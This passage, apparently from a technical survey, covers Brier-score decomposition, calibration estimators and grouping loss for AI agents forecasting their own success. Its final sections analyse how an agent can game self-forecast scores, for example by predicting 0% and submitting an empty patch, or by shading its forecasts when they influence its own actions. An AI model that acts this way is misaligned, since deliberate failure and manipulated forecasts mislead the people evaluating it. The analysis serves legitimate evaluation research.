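Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, proved that this split exists for every strictly proper score. Their decomposition compares a forecaster with the best possible one, which they noted earlier decompositions had not done, while Murphy's compares it with the base rate. Murphy's UNC − RES equals the grouping loss plus the irreducible part. The majority reading therefore requires REL to exceed those two combined, so a claim of dominance that holds on that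 reading also holds on the self-knowledge reading.

To continue the example, suppose that half of the tasks with a forecast of 0.9 have a propensity of 0.8 and half have 0.2. Half of the tasks with a forecast of 0.6 have a propensity of 0.4, and the agent never solves the other half. The average propensities are then 0.5 and 0.2, equal to the observed success rates. The variances of the propensities are 0.09 and 0.04, so the grouping loss is

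$$\tfrac12(0.09)+\tfrac12(0.04)=0.065$$

The irreducible part averages $\pi(1-\pi)$ over the four kinds of task:

$$\tfrac14(0.16+0.16+0.24+0)=0.14$$

Together they make up the 0.205. REL is about 2.5 times the grouping loss, so the claim holds on the self-knowledge reading as well as the baseline reading.

The outside forecaster from the earlier comparison, which forecasts either 0.5 or 0.2, is also consistent with these propensities. It gives one forecast to the 0.8 and 0.4 tasks and the other to the 0.2 and impossible tasks.

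| Forecasts for the same 200 tasks | REL | RES | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Brier score | Miscalibration dominates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.0225 | 0.065 | 0.14 | 0.365 | baseline and self-knowledge readings |
| Half as optimistic: 0.7 or 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.0225 | 0.065 | 0.14 | 0.245 | baseline reading only |
| Outside forecaster: 0.5 or 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.175 | none |
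| Always 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.0875 | 0.14 | 0.2275 | none |
| Each task's propensity | 0 | 0.0875 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.140 | none |

The baseline reading can mislead about the half-as-optimistic agent's main error. Its forecasts score worse than a constant, and correcting its calibration would bring its score just below the constant's. But it would gain more from learning to tell the 0.8 tasks from the 0.2 tasks.

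The majority reading can mislead in the other direction. Suppose an agent's results never vary from run to run, and it forecasts 0.6 before every task it will solve and 0.3 before every task it won't. With a base rate of 0.35, its REL is 0.1145, which is its entire Brier score. That score is still about half the 0.2275 it would get by always forecasting the base rate.

Which reading to use depends on the decision. An employer who must choose now between an agent's raw probabilities and its track record needs the baseline reading. The majority reading gives the share of the score that a perfect correction would remove, but it counts chance as poor discrimination by the agent, even though no amount of self-knowledge can remove chance. The self-knowledge reading fits the claim that an agent knows which tasks it can do but assigns them the wrong probabilities.

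A perfect self-predictor may be an unfair standard, since perhaps nobody could tell a 0.8 task from a 0.2 task without attempting it. The split doesn't show how much of the grouping loss was avoidable. Comparison with an outside forecaster shows that some of it was, because any grouping loss the forecaster avoids was avoidable with the information it had. In the example, the forecaster avoids 0.04 of the agent's grouping loss of 0.065.

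### Why repeated runs help

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could be as good as possible or quite poor, depending on how much of the 0.15 is irreducible. It is hard to tell which, because grouping loss depends on the true probabilities, which are normally unknown. For example, each day's weather happens only once, so a calibrated record of 70% forecasts looks the same whether every day had a 70% chance of rain or rain was certain on 70% of the days and impossible on the rest.

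Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with similar confidence, use a decision tree to divide them into regions, and check whether the success rate differs between regions. They tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images showing familiar objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, and found substantial grouping loss in most of them. One classifier, ConvNeXt, remained strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another even after recalibration had fixed its average. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs, so a result from familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the idea to generative language models and claims to be the first to do so.

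The same method works when an agent runs each task only once. Suppose an agent assigns a 0.9 chance of success to every task in a set split equally between two programming languages, and solves 70% of the tasks in one language and 30% in the other. The grouping loss among those tasks is at least 0.04, apart from sampling error. It could be much larger, because tasks in the same language may also differ in their chance of success.

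With repeated runs, an experimenter doesn't have to guess at the regions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, estimate each task's success probability directly from independent runs. Two runs per task are enough to estimate the irreducible part, though not enough to say much about any single task. Two independent runs disagree with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$, so the irreducible part is half of the share of tasks on which they disagree. In the example, two runs would disagree on 28% of the tasks on average, which gives 0.14. Subtracting RES and the irreducible part from UNC leaves the grouping loss:

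$$0.2275-0.0225-0.14=0.065$$

Treating the observed success rates as the propensities would be a mistake. Milletarì and Kundu warn that tasks with identical propensities can have different success rates after a few runs, purely by luck. With $R$ runs per task, the expected variance of the observed rates is the variance of the propensities plus the irreducible part divided by $R$. Two runs in the example would give 0.0875 + 0.07 = 0.1575, nearly twice the variance of the propensities.

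An agent's propensity to succeed differs between tasks, and chance also has a large effect on its results. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, a model listed as Opus failed 8 of 25 tasks on all eight attempts, completed 6 on all eight, and had mixed results on the other 11. A single propensity shared by all the tasks could not plausibly produce so many at both extremes, since an agent with a propensity of 0.5 has only a 1 in 256 chance of completing a task on all eight attempts.

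Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real software projects. One agent, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym tools, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. They estimated that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. Both figures would be 34.4% if the task alone decided the outcome, and they would be 88% and 0.5% if every task had the same chance of being solved.

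These figures pin down the irreducible part fairly closely. Let $v=\pi(1-\pi)$ for a given task. The chance that five runs give mixed results is

$$1-\pi^5-(1-\pi)^5=5v(1-v)$$

Since $v$ is at most 0.25, this chance lies between $3.75v$ and $5v$. The agent had mixed results on 52.9% − 15.5%, or 37.4%, of the tasks, so the average of $v$ lies between 0.075 and 0.100. A perfect self-predictor would have a Brier score in that range, while a constant forecast of 34.4% would score 0.226. For Devstral-2, a stronger agent that solved 63.5% of the tasks, the irreducible part is between 0.054 and 0.072, and a constant forecast would score 0.232. For both agents, more than half of the outcome variance comes from differences between tasks that a forecaster could in principle know about.

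Bjarnason and colleagues also tried to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, but the results still varied between runs. They attribute this to rounding in parallel computation and similar technical causes. In two such runs on a task from the Django web framework, the model produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It patched the wrong place in the first run and solved the task in the second. A forecast made before the start couldn't have distinguished the two runs, but one made halfway through might have. The irreducible part therefore depends on when the agent gives its forecast.

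To repeat a run, the experimenter must restore the starting state. This is easy for code in a sandbox, harder for an agent that works on live websites, and impossible when one attempt changes the conditions for the next.

### What two published numbers can settle

Many studies report only an average forecast and a success rate. The squared difference between them is a lower bound on miscalibration:

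$$\text{REL}\ge(\bar p-\bar y)^2$$

To see why, let $g_k=P_k-f_k$ be the gap in group $k$. The weighted average of the gaps is $\bar p-\bar y$, and REL is the weighted average of their squares. REL minus $(\bar p-\bar y)^2$ is therefore the variance of the gaps, which can't be negative. Kull and Flach call $(\bar p-\bar y)^2$ the adjustment loss and treat it as the part of miscalibration that is easiest to remove.

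RES, UNC − RES and the grouping loss are each at most UNC (for the grouping loss, up to sampling error). If the squared difference is larger than UNC, then miscalibration dominates on all three readings, and we can conclude this without seeing the individual forecasts.

Kaddour and colleagues report such a case. Coding agents built on Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, and the forecasts averaged 77%. The 77% is a mean over tasks and not a typical or most common answer, because they define overconfidence as the mean estimate minus the base rate and give it as 0.55. Then

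$$\text{REL}\ge0.55^2\approx0.30\qquad\text{UNC}=0.22\times0.78\approx0.17$$

The agents made these forecasts after reviewing a finished patch, so strictly speaking they were judging work already done. The same model's forecasts before the work started averaged 99%, which raises the bound to 0.59.

A published Brier score gives a second bound, because REL − RES equals the Brier score minus UNC, and RES cannot be negative. For the reviewing agents, the score of 0.65 means REL is at least 0.48, about three quarters of the score.

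The bound is less useful for better agents. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues built on GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, while the reviewers' forecasts averaged 73%. The squared difference is 0.14, below the UNC of 0.23. The forecasts' Brier score of 0.40 establishes the claim on the baseline reading but does not settle it on the majority reading. On the self-knowledge reading, miscalibration would dominate even with no resolution if the irreducible part exceeded about 0.055. The estimates for DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 suggest it probably does, though those are different agents on a different benchmark.

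An overconfident agent can meet the two-number condition only if it succeeds less than half the time. Its mean forecast must be above 63% at a success rate of 22%, and above 83% at a success rate of 35%. At 50%, even if the agent forecasts 100% every time, the squared gap between its mean forecast and its success rate only equals UNC.

REL can be large even when the average forecast is close to the base rate, because opposite errors can cancel. In an eight-case example from Kull and Flach, the average forecast is 0.6 and the base rate is 0.625, so the lower bound on REL is only 0.0006, but REL is 0.031, about fifty times as large.

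### When the success rate changes

Miscalibration is a gap between what an agent predicts and what it does, so it can shrink because the agent gets better at its tasks, even if its predictions stay the same. Suppose an agent says 0.8 before every task and solves half of them. Its REL is 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.34, whereas always forecasting the base rate would score 0.25. If a later version still says 0.8 every time but solves 80% of the tasks, its REL falls to zero and its Brier score to 0.16. A chart of calibration across model versions would show a large improvement, although the agent has learned nothing about itself and its resolution is zero in both versions.

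A forecaster that always states the base rate must at least know that rate. This agent didn't need to know it, because the base rate changed to match its forecast.

Milletarì and Kundu report that reinforcement fine-tuning raised a Qwen model's success rate on banking-support tasks from 48% to 62%. If the model had forecast a 62% chance of success before every such task, training would have lowered its REL from about 0.02 to zero without any change in its forecasts. Calibration also depends on the task mix. After the same training, the success rate was 68% on retail tasks and 55% on consulting tasks, so a constant 62% forecast would look underconfident on the retail tasks and overconfident on the consulting tasks.

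Harder benchmarks have the reverse effect. If the agent that always predicts a 0.8 chance of success is tested on tasks where it solves 30%, its REL rises to 0.25, even though its self-knowledge is no worse.

A comparison of REL between two models should therefore also report their average forecasts and success rates, to show whether the forecasts changed or only the success rates did. A more direct check is to give the better model tasks hard enough to bring its success rate back to 50%. If its forecasts reflect its limits even partly, they should fall too. If it still forecasts 0.8, its REL will be 0.09 again.

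## Estimating the parts from limited data

The decomposition compares each forecast value with how often the event happened when that value was forecast. In a study with a few hundred forecasts, chance affects these frequencies and, on average, makes forecasters look more miscalibrated than they are.

### Why small samples inflate miscalibration

Suppose a forecaster states $P_k$ in $n_k$ cases, and the long-run frequency of the event in such cases is $q_k$. If the cases are independent, the observed frequency $f_k$ varies around $q_k$ with variance $q_k(1-q_k)/n_k$. The expected squared gap is therefore

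$$E\left[(P_k-f_k)^2\right]=(P_k-q_k)^2+\frac{q_k(1-q_k)}{n_k}$$

REL weights each group by $n_k/N$, which cancels the $n_k$ in the last term. On average, REL computed from the observed frequencies is too high by

$$\frac1N\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$$

A group of five forecasts adds about as much to the upward bias in REL as a group of fifty. With ten groups, 200 forecasts and an average $q(1-q)$ of 0.2, the bias is 10 × 0.2 / 200 = 0.01, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a REL of about 0.01.

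The Brier score is a simple average and has no such bias, so the biases in its parts must cancel. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that REL is too high, UNC is too low, and RES can be biased in either direction. The bias in UNC is small, about $\bar y(1-\bar y)/N$.

In the extreme case where every forecast has a different value, each group holds one case and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. REL then equals the whole Brier score and RES equals UNC, so any forecaster's entire error would be counted as miscalibration.

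The bias therefore favours the claim that miscalibration dominates, but more on some readings than others. The majority reading compares REL with UNC − RES. In the ten-bin example, REL is about 0.01 too high and UNC − RES about 0.01 too low, so the comparison is biased towards miscalibration by about 0.02. The self-knowledge reading has the same bias, because the grouping loss is UNC − RES minus the irreducible part. The baseline reading is much less affected, because it depends only on whether the Brier score exceeds UNC, and with 200 forecasts the bias in UNC is at most 0.00125.

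Bröcker also points out in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that uncorrected estimates of the parts overstate how good a score recalibration could reach.

The usual correction estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it:

$$\text{REL}_c=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left[(P_k-f_k)^2-\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k-1}\right]$$

RES loses the same amount, and both RES and UNC gain $\bar y(1-\bar y)/(N-1)$, so the parts still add up to the Brier score. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, credit the debiased estimator of calibration error to Bröcker and to Ferro and Fricker. For the agent in the worked example, which forecasts only 0.9 or 0.6, the correction lowers REL from 0.160 to 0.158. The correction matters far more when the forecasts are spread over many bins.

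Some bias remains after the correction. The noise in a bin can't be estimated from a single forecast, and no unbiased decomposition exists, as Ferro and Fricker prove. The corrected REL can also be negative for a well-calibrated forecaster. Experimenters should report the negative value, since rounding it up to zero brings some of the bias back.

### Grouping the forecasts

Fewer bins mean less noise, but wide bins cause a different error, because Murphy's three parts are only sure to add up if all forecasts in a group are equal. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, work out what is missing otherwise. Within a bin, the mean squared error is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. The error is $p-y$, so its variance is the variance of the outcomes, plus the variance of the forecasts, minus twice their covariance.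 Averaging over the bins gives

$$B=\text{REL}-\text{RES}+\text{UNC}+\text{WBV}-\text{WBC}$$

WBV is the average variance of the forecasts within bins, and WBC is twice the average covariance between forecasts and outcomes within bins. REL now uses the mean forecast in each bin.

Suppose an experimenter puts the worked example's forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 into a single bin. REL is still 0.16, but RES falls from 0.0225 to zero, because the frequency in a bin that holds every case is the base rate. REL − RES + UNC is then 0.3875, although the Brier score is 0.365. The within-bin terms, 0.0225 and 0.045, make up the difference. (With one bin for everything, the formula is the same as Yates's.)

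Stephenson and colleagues tested the decomposition on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the three traditional parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score of 0.19. Stephenson and colleagues suggest combining the resolution with the within-bin variance and covariance, as RES − WBV + WBC, which depends less on bin width.

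Stated probabilities often don't need to be binned. Language models tend to answer in round numbers, so a few hundred forecasts may contain only ten or so distinct values. The experimenter can then group the forecasts by exact value, as the early weather studies did, which makes the within-bin terms zero. A rare value, such as a lone "72%", can inflate REL as much as a large group does. It is reasonable to merge it with the nearest common value if the experimenter fixes the rule before looking at the outcomes. Token probabilities and averages of several answers to the same question are nearly continuous, so they need another method.

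### The CORP method

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, show that hand-picked bins can give unstable results. They plotted observed frequencies against 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and the plot changed drastically between nine, ten and eleven bins. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin doesn't solve the problem, typically because the same forecast value occurs several times at a boundary.

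Their alternative, CORP, derives the bins from the data. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting probabilities that never decrease as the forecast rises. The procedure, known as pooling adjacent violators, is short:

1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, and put equal forecasts in one block. The fitted value of a block is the frequency of the event in it.
2. Go up the list. Whenever a block has a lower fitted value than the block before it, merge the two and use their joint frequency.
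3. After each merger, compare the new block with the one before it, and merge again if necessary.
4. Compute the Brier scores of the original forecasts ($B$), of the fitted values ($B_C$), and of a constant forecast of the base rate ($B_R$).

The parts are then differences between scores, as in Siegert's version of the decomposition:

$$\text{MCB}=B-B_C\qquad\text{DSC}=B_R-B_C\qquad\text{UNC}=B_R$$

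MCB is miscalibration and DSC is discrimination. Neither can be negative, and $B=\text{MCB}-\text{DSC}+\text{UNC}$ holds exactly.

Suppose an agent makes six forecasts and solves two of the tasks:

| Forecast | Solved | Fitted value | Squared error of forecast | Squared error of fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | yes | 1/3 | 0.16 | 0.444 |
| 0.7 | no | 1/3 | 0.49 | 0.111 |
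| 0.8 | no | 1/3 | 0.64 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | yes | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | no | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.425 | 0.194 |

The failure at 0.7 comes after the success at 0.6, so the two merge into a block with a success frequency of 1/2. The failure at 0.8 counts as 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins the block and lowers the frequency to 1/3. The success at 0.9 counts as 1, which is above 1/3, so it starts a new block. The failure at 1.0 joins this second block and lowers its frequency to 1/2. That is still above the first block's 1/3, so the procedure stops.

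The base rate is 1/3, so UNC is 0.222. MCB is 0.425 − 0.194 = 0.231, and DSC is 0.222 − 0.194 = 0.028. Grouping the same six forecasts by exact value would give a REL of 0.425 and a RES of 0.222, as if the agent could tell exactly which tasks it would solve.

If the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts, CORP gives the same parts as Murphy's formula. In the Niamey data, the European weather centre's ensemble forecasts had an MCB of 0.066 and a DSC of 0.044, so they scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. CORP fitted the same value, 48.1%, to every forecast between 40% and 81%.

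CORP reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the fitted values are perfectly calibrated on the data used for the fit, however small the sample. MCB, like REL, is therefore too high in small samples. To estimate the excess, an experimenter can simulate outcomes as if the stated probabilities were correct, run CORP on them, and repeat this a thousand times. If the simulations often produce an MCB of 0.02 or more, an observed MCB of 0.02 is weak evidence of miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw some of the uncertainty bands on their diagrams in a similar way.

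Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate with a straight line instead, which allows formal tests of the parts. A line has only an intercept and a slope to estimate, so it overfits less, but it misses nonlinear miscalibration.

### When the self-assessment is inverted

CORP assumes that events with higher forecasts are at least as frequent as events with lower ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that practitioners routinely dismiss falling calibration curves as artifacts. Roelofs and colleagues add a theoretical reason to expect rising curves, but it applies to classifiers trained by maximum likelihood and doesn't obviously extend to the percentages a language model states for its own future actions.

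Suppose an agent says 0.5 before 50 tasks and solves 35 of them, and says 0.6 before 50 others and solves 20. The difference in success rates is more than three standard errors, so it is probably not luck. Grouping by exact value gives a REL of 0.04 and a RES of 0.0225. CORP merges all the forecasts into one block at 0.55, which gives an MCB of 0.0175 and a DSC of zero. Both decompositions add up to the Brier score of 0.265, but the CORP one doesn't show that the forecasts are informative if their order is reversed.

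*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that the inversion appears as a horizontal segment on a CORP diagram. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) likewise warns that isotonic regression gives sub-optimal results when the true curve is not monotonic. A forecaster with no information also produces a horizontal segment, but its AUROC would be about 0.5, while this agent's is 0.35.

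### Expected calibration error and its variants

Machine-learning papers more often report the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left|\bar p_k-f_k\right|$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the mean forecast in bin $k$. It is easy to read, since an ECE of 0.4 means that the forecasts are off by 40 percentage points on average. But it isn't a term of the Brier score, so comparing it with RES or UNC makes no sense.

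ECE can detect errors that a comparison of averages misses. The inverted agent's mean forecast and success rate are both 0.55, because its errors of −0.2 and +0.2 cancel. With a separate bin for each distinct forecast value, its ECE is 0.2, because ECE uses absolute gaps, which can't cancel between bins. Errors can still cancel within a bin, so the result can depend on where the boundaries fall. Five bins of equal width put a boundary at 0.6. If the software assigns a forecast of exactly 0.6 to the upper bin, ECE is 0.2, but if it assigns it to the lower bin, ECE is zero. Models that answer in round numbers will often produce forecasts that fall on such boundaries.

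ECE is not a proper score either. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a forecaster can push it toward zero by always stating the overall accuracy. In small samples, such a forecaster can even get a lower ECE than a perfect one. On 200 tasks, 50 each with propensities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, a perfect self-predictor states these propensities and has an expected ECE of about 0.036, entirely from noise. A forecaster that says 0.35 every time has an expected ECE of about 0.021, because all its forecasts fall in one bin. The expected Brier scores, 0.14 for the perfect self-predictor and 0.2275 for the constant forecaster, rank the two correctly.

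The noise is worse with more bins. If a calibrated forecaster's 200 forecasts fill ten bins equally, and $q(1-q)$ is 0.2 in each, chance alone typically puts a bin's observed frequency about 0.08 away from its forecast, so ECE is about 0.08. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, report ECE from ten equal-width bins for agents that answer 287 questions about world events. With that many questions, a calibrated forecaster with evenly spread forecasts would have an ECE of about 0.06, so small differences between agents could easily be noise.

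Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulation. They generated a million samples of 200 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model, and the standard ECE with 15 bins was systematically large. Their ECE is the square root of the mean squared gap, not the mean absolute gap. The bias is worst for calibrated models because of the square root. An excess of 0.01 in the squared gap raises a true error of zero to 0.1, but raises a true error of 0.4 only to 0.412.

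Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, correct the squared calibration error by subtracting the noise in each bin. The number of forecasts needed for a given precision then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of linearly. They found no exact formula for the absolute gap, so they subtract a bias estimated by assuming that each bin's frequency is normally distributed, a method they call heuristic. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) computes the same correction faster by integrating instead of drawing random samples.

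Another variant, ECE-sweep, increases the number of equally filled bins until the observed frequencies stop rising from bin to bin, then uses the last number for which they still rose. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator did better for calibrated models and ECE-sweep for miscalibrated ones. They also used ECE to choose between recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE gave the best method for three classifiers, and choosing by ECE-sweep gave it for seven. ECE-sweep depends on the same assumption as CORP, so it is a poor choice for a forecaster that may be inverted.

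Smooth calibration error does away with bins:

$$\text{smCE}=\max_w\left|\frac1N\sum_i w(p_i)(y_i-p_i)\right|$$

The maximum is over all functions $w$ with values between −1 and 1 and a slope never steeper than 1, so nearly equal forecasts must get nearly equal weights. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks and says 0.51 before each success and 0.49 before each failure. ECE is 0.49 if forecasts are grouped by exact value and zero if they all share a bin. Smooth calibration error is 0.005, because moving every forecast by 0.01, to 0.5, would make the agent calibrated. REL, grouped by exact value, is 0.24, because replacing 0.51 with 1 and 0.49 with 0 would remove the whole Brier score. Smooth calibration error measures roughly how far the forecasts are from being calibrated, while REL measures how much correcting them could lower the Brier score. The claim that miscalibration dominates the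 Brier score is about REL. Smooth calibration error isn't proper either, since a constant forecast of the base rate gets zero.

### Several runs of one task

All the corrections above assume independent cases, and Dimitriadis and colleagues note that their uncertainty bands do too. Agent experiments often break this assumption by running each task several times. If the agent solves a task once, it will probably solve it again, so eight runs of one task provide less information than single runs of eight tasks.

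Let $\rho$ be the share of the outcome variance that comes from differences between tasks. With $R$ runs per task, the variance of the measured success rate is larger than for independent cases by a factor of

$$1+(R-1)\rho$$

For the worked example's propensities, $\rho$ is 0.0875 / 0.2275, or 0.38. If 200 outcomes come from 25 tasks with eight runs each, the factor is 3.7, and the success rate is only as precise as one estimated from 54 independent cases. The bias of REL grows by a similar factor, so the usual correction is much too small. Running each of 100 tasks twice lowers the factor to 1.4 with the same total number of runs, and two runs per task is the minimum needed to estimate the irreducible part.

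To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter should resample by task. This means drawing 25 tasks at random with replacement, taking all eight runs of each task drawn, recomputing the whole decomposition, and repeating this several thousand times. If many tasks come from the same software project, drawing whole projects is safer. To compare two forecasters, the experimenter uses the same draws for both and looks at the difference. Resampling adds noise of its own, which pushes REL up again, so the spread of the resampled values is more trustworthy than their average.

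### Noisy rates and rare acts

Experimenters who run each task several times can also correlate the forecasts with the measured rates. Even a perfect self-predictor won't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain luck that nobody could predict. The highest correlation it can expect, called the noise ceiling, is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\pi)}{\text{Var}(\pi)+\frac1R\,\overline{\pi(1-\pi)}}}$$

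where the bar denotes the average over tasks. In the worked example, the ceiling is 0.62 with one run per task, 0.91 with eight and 0.96 with twenty. A correlation of 0.6 would be nearly perfect in the first case and mediocre in the last.

The ceiling is much lower for rare actions. Suppose an agent never breaks a rule in half the situations and breaks it 4% of the time in the other half. The ceiling is then 0.38 with eight runs per situation.

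The Brier score is also hard to interpret when acts are rare. At a base rate of 1%, always predicting 0 scores 0.01, which looks excellent, and always predicting 1% scores 0.0099. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 conversations. A good forecaster assigns a 30% probability to 20 of the conversations, which include six of the violations, and 0.4% to the others. It has found 60% of the violations in 2% of the conversations, but its Brier score is 0.0082, only 0.0017 better than always predicting 1%. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) reports that the clinical literature often misinterprets the score, and a reader could easily mistake 0.01 for a sign of foresight here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise warn that standard calibration metrics miss actions that models take at very low probabilities.

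Sample size is the more basic obstacle. At a base rate of 1%, an experiment with 300 independent conversations has a 5% chance of recording no violations, which would leave no discrimination to measure. Experimenters can test more of the situations where violations are likely, but this changes the base rate, so they have to weight the cases back to their normal proportions before drawing conclusions about ordinary use.

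### What others need to check a decomposition

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. That would be an improvement, but readers can't calculate the parts of the Brier score from an ECE or Brier score alone.

Ideally, an experimenter publishes a file with one row per run, giving the task, run number, stated probability and outcome, along with the prompt and settings that produced the forecasts. If the tasks are confidential, the experimenter can instead publish a table of the number of cases at each distinct forecast value and the number in which the event happened. Readers can compute REL, RES, UNC, ECE, AUROC and the CORP parts from this table, using any bins they like. They can't use it to resample by task, so the experimenter should also report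 intervals from that resampling, together with the number of tasks and of runs per task.

The table should also include missing forecasts. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some questions, mostly political ones, and each model's scores cover only the questions it answered. The same paper reports a "Brier Index", defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Readers have to convert the index back to a Brier score before splitting it into parts, because the parts add up only on the original scale.

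## When the forecaster controls the outcome

The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected Brier score assumes that the forecast does not change what happens. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules still makes it. The assumption is safe for rain forecasts but may fail when an AI agent predicts its own actions, because a language model generates each word from all the text before it. If an agent writes "I will probably refuse" and the request arrives later in the same conversation, that sentence is part of the input from which the model generates its reply.

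### An agent that keeps its word

Suppose an agent states a probability $p$ and then acts with exactly that probability. Its expected Brier loss is

$$(p-p)^2+p(1-p)=p(1-p)$$

If an agent forecasts that it will take an action with probability p, and then takes it with that probability, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.09 for 90%, and zero for 0% or 100%. Lower scores are better, so the agent can improve its score by becoming more predictable, even though it is perfectly calibrated whatever it forecasts.

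Suppose an agent forecasts a 100% chance of refusing for an arbitrary half of the requests and 0% for the rest, then acts accordingly. REL is zero, RES equals UNC, and AUROC is 1. The agent needed no knowledge of its own tendencies for this. Without being asked for forecasts, it might have refused 70% of the requests, and nobody could tell that from the data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly describes predictors of social events that influence the data, yet whose predictions no feasible computation can distinguish from the true outcomes.

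An employer may be glad of an agent that does what it announces, but the score then measures how well it keeps promises.

An agent that forecasts its own success can fail almost any task on purpose, but it can't make itself solve a task that is too hard for it. If it were judged only on its Brier score, it could forecast a 0% chance of success, submit an empty patch, and get a perfect score of 0 every time.

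### Partial influence

Now suppose that the forecast has only some influence, so that after stating $p$ the agent acts with probability

$$f(p)=0.3+0.25p$$

A forecast is self-consistent if the agent acts with the probability it stated. Solving $p=0.3+0.25p$ gives 0.40. The expected loss, however, is

$$p^2-2p\,f(p)+f(p)=0.5p^2-0.35p+0.3$$

Its derivative is $p-0.35$, so the loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.35. The agent then acts with probability 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.35, or 0.3875. Its expected loss is 0.23875, compared with 0.24 for the self-consistent forecast.

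The lower forecast makes the act a little rarer, which reduces the variance of the outcome from 0.24 to 0.2373. This lowers the Brier score by about 0.0027, while the gap between 0.35 and 0.3875 adds only 0.0014. The agent improves its score by making itself slightly miscalibrated, which is possible because it can now change UNC.

The gain here is tiny, but it grows with the forecast's influence on the act. In the table, the slope of $f$ varies while the self-consistent forecast stays at 0.40, with an expected loss of 0.24. The slope is the change in the probability of the act per unit change in the forecast.

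| Slope | Forecast with the lowest expected loss | Probability of the act | Gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.0375 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | same as the forecast | 0 | 0 |

With a slope of 0.5, the best-scoring agent says it will never do something it does a fifth of the time. At higher slopes, the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency shrinks again, because the forecast can't go below zero and the agent's behaviour follows it more closely.

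### Optimal and stable forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave names to the two kinds of forecast. It calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is about. In one of its examples, a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when its own effect on the outcome is included. It is performatively stable if no other prediction would have a lower expected loss on the outcomes that this one brings about. The case with a slope of 0.25 is an instance of the paper's coin example, in which the coin's bias depends on the forecast. The optimal forecast is 0.35 and the stable one is 0.40.

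Repeated correction can lead to the stable forecast. Suppose the agent first says 0.60 and an experimenter finds that it acts 45% of the time. The agent then says 0.45 and acts 41.25% of the time, then says 0.4125 and acts 40.3% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the outcomes don't respond too strongly to the predictions. If any of these conditions fails, the retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to many more problems by showing that algorithms designed to minimize regret (their shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) also reach stability.

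### What proper scores still guarantee

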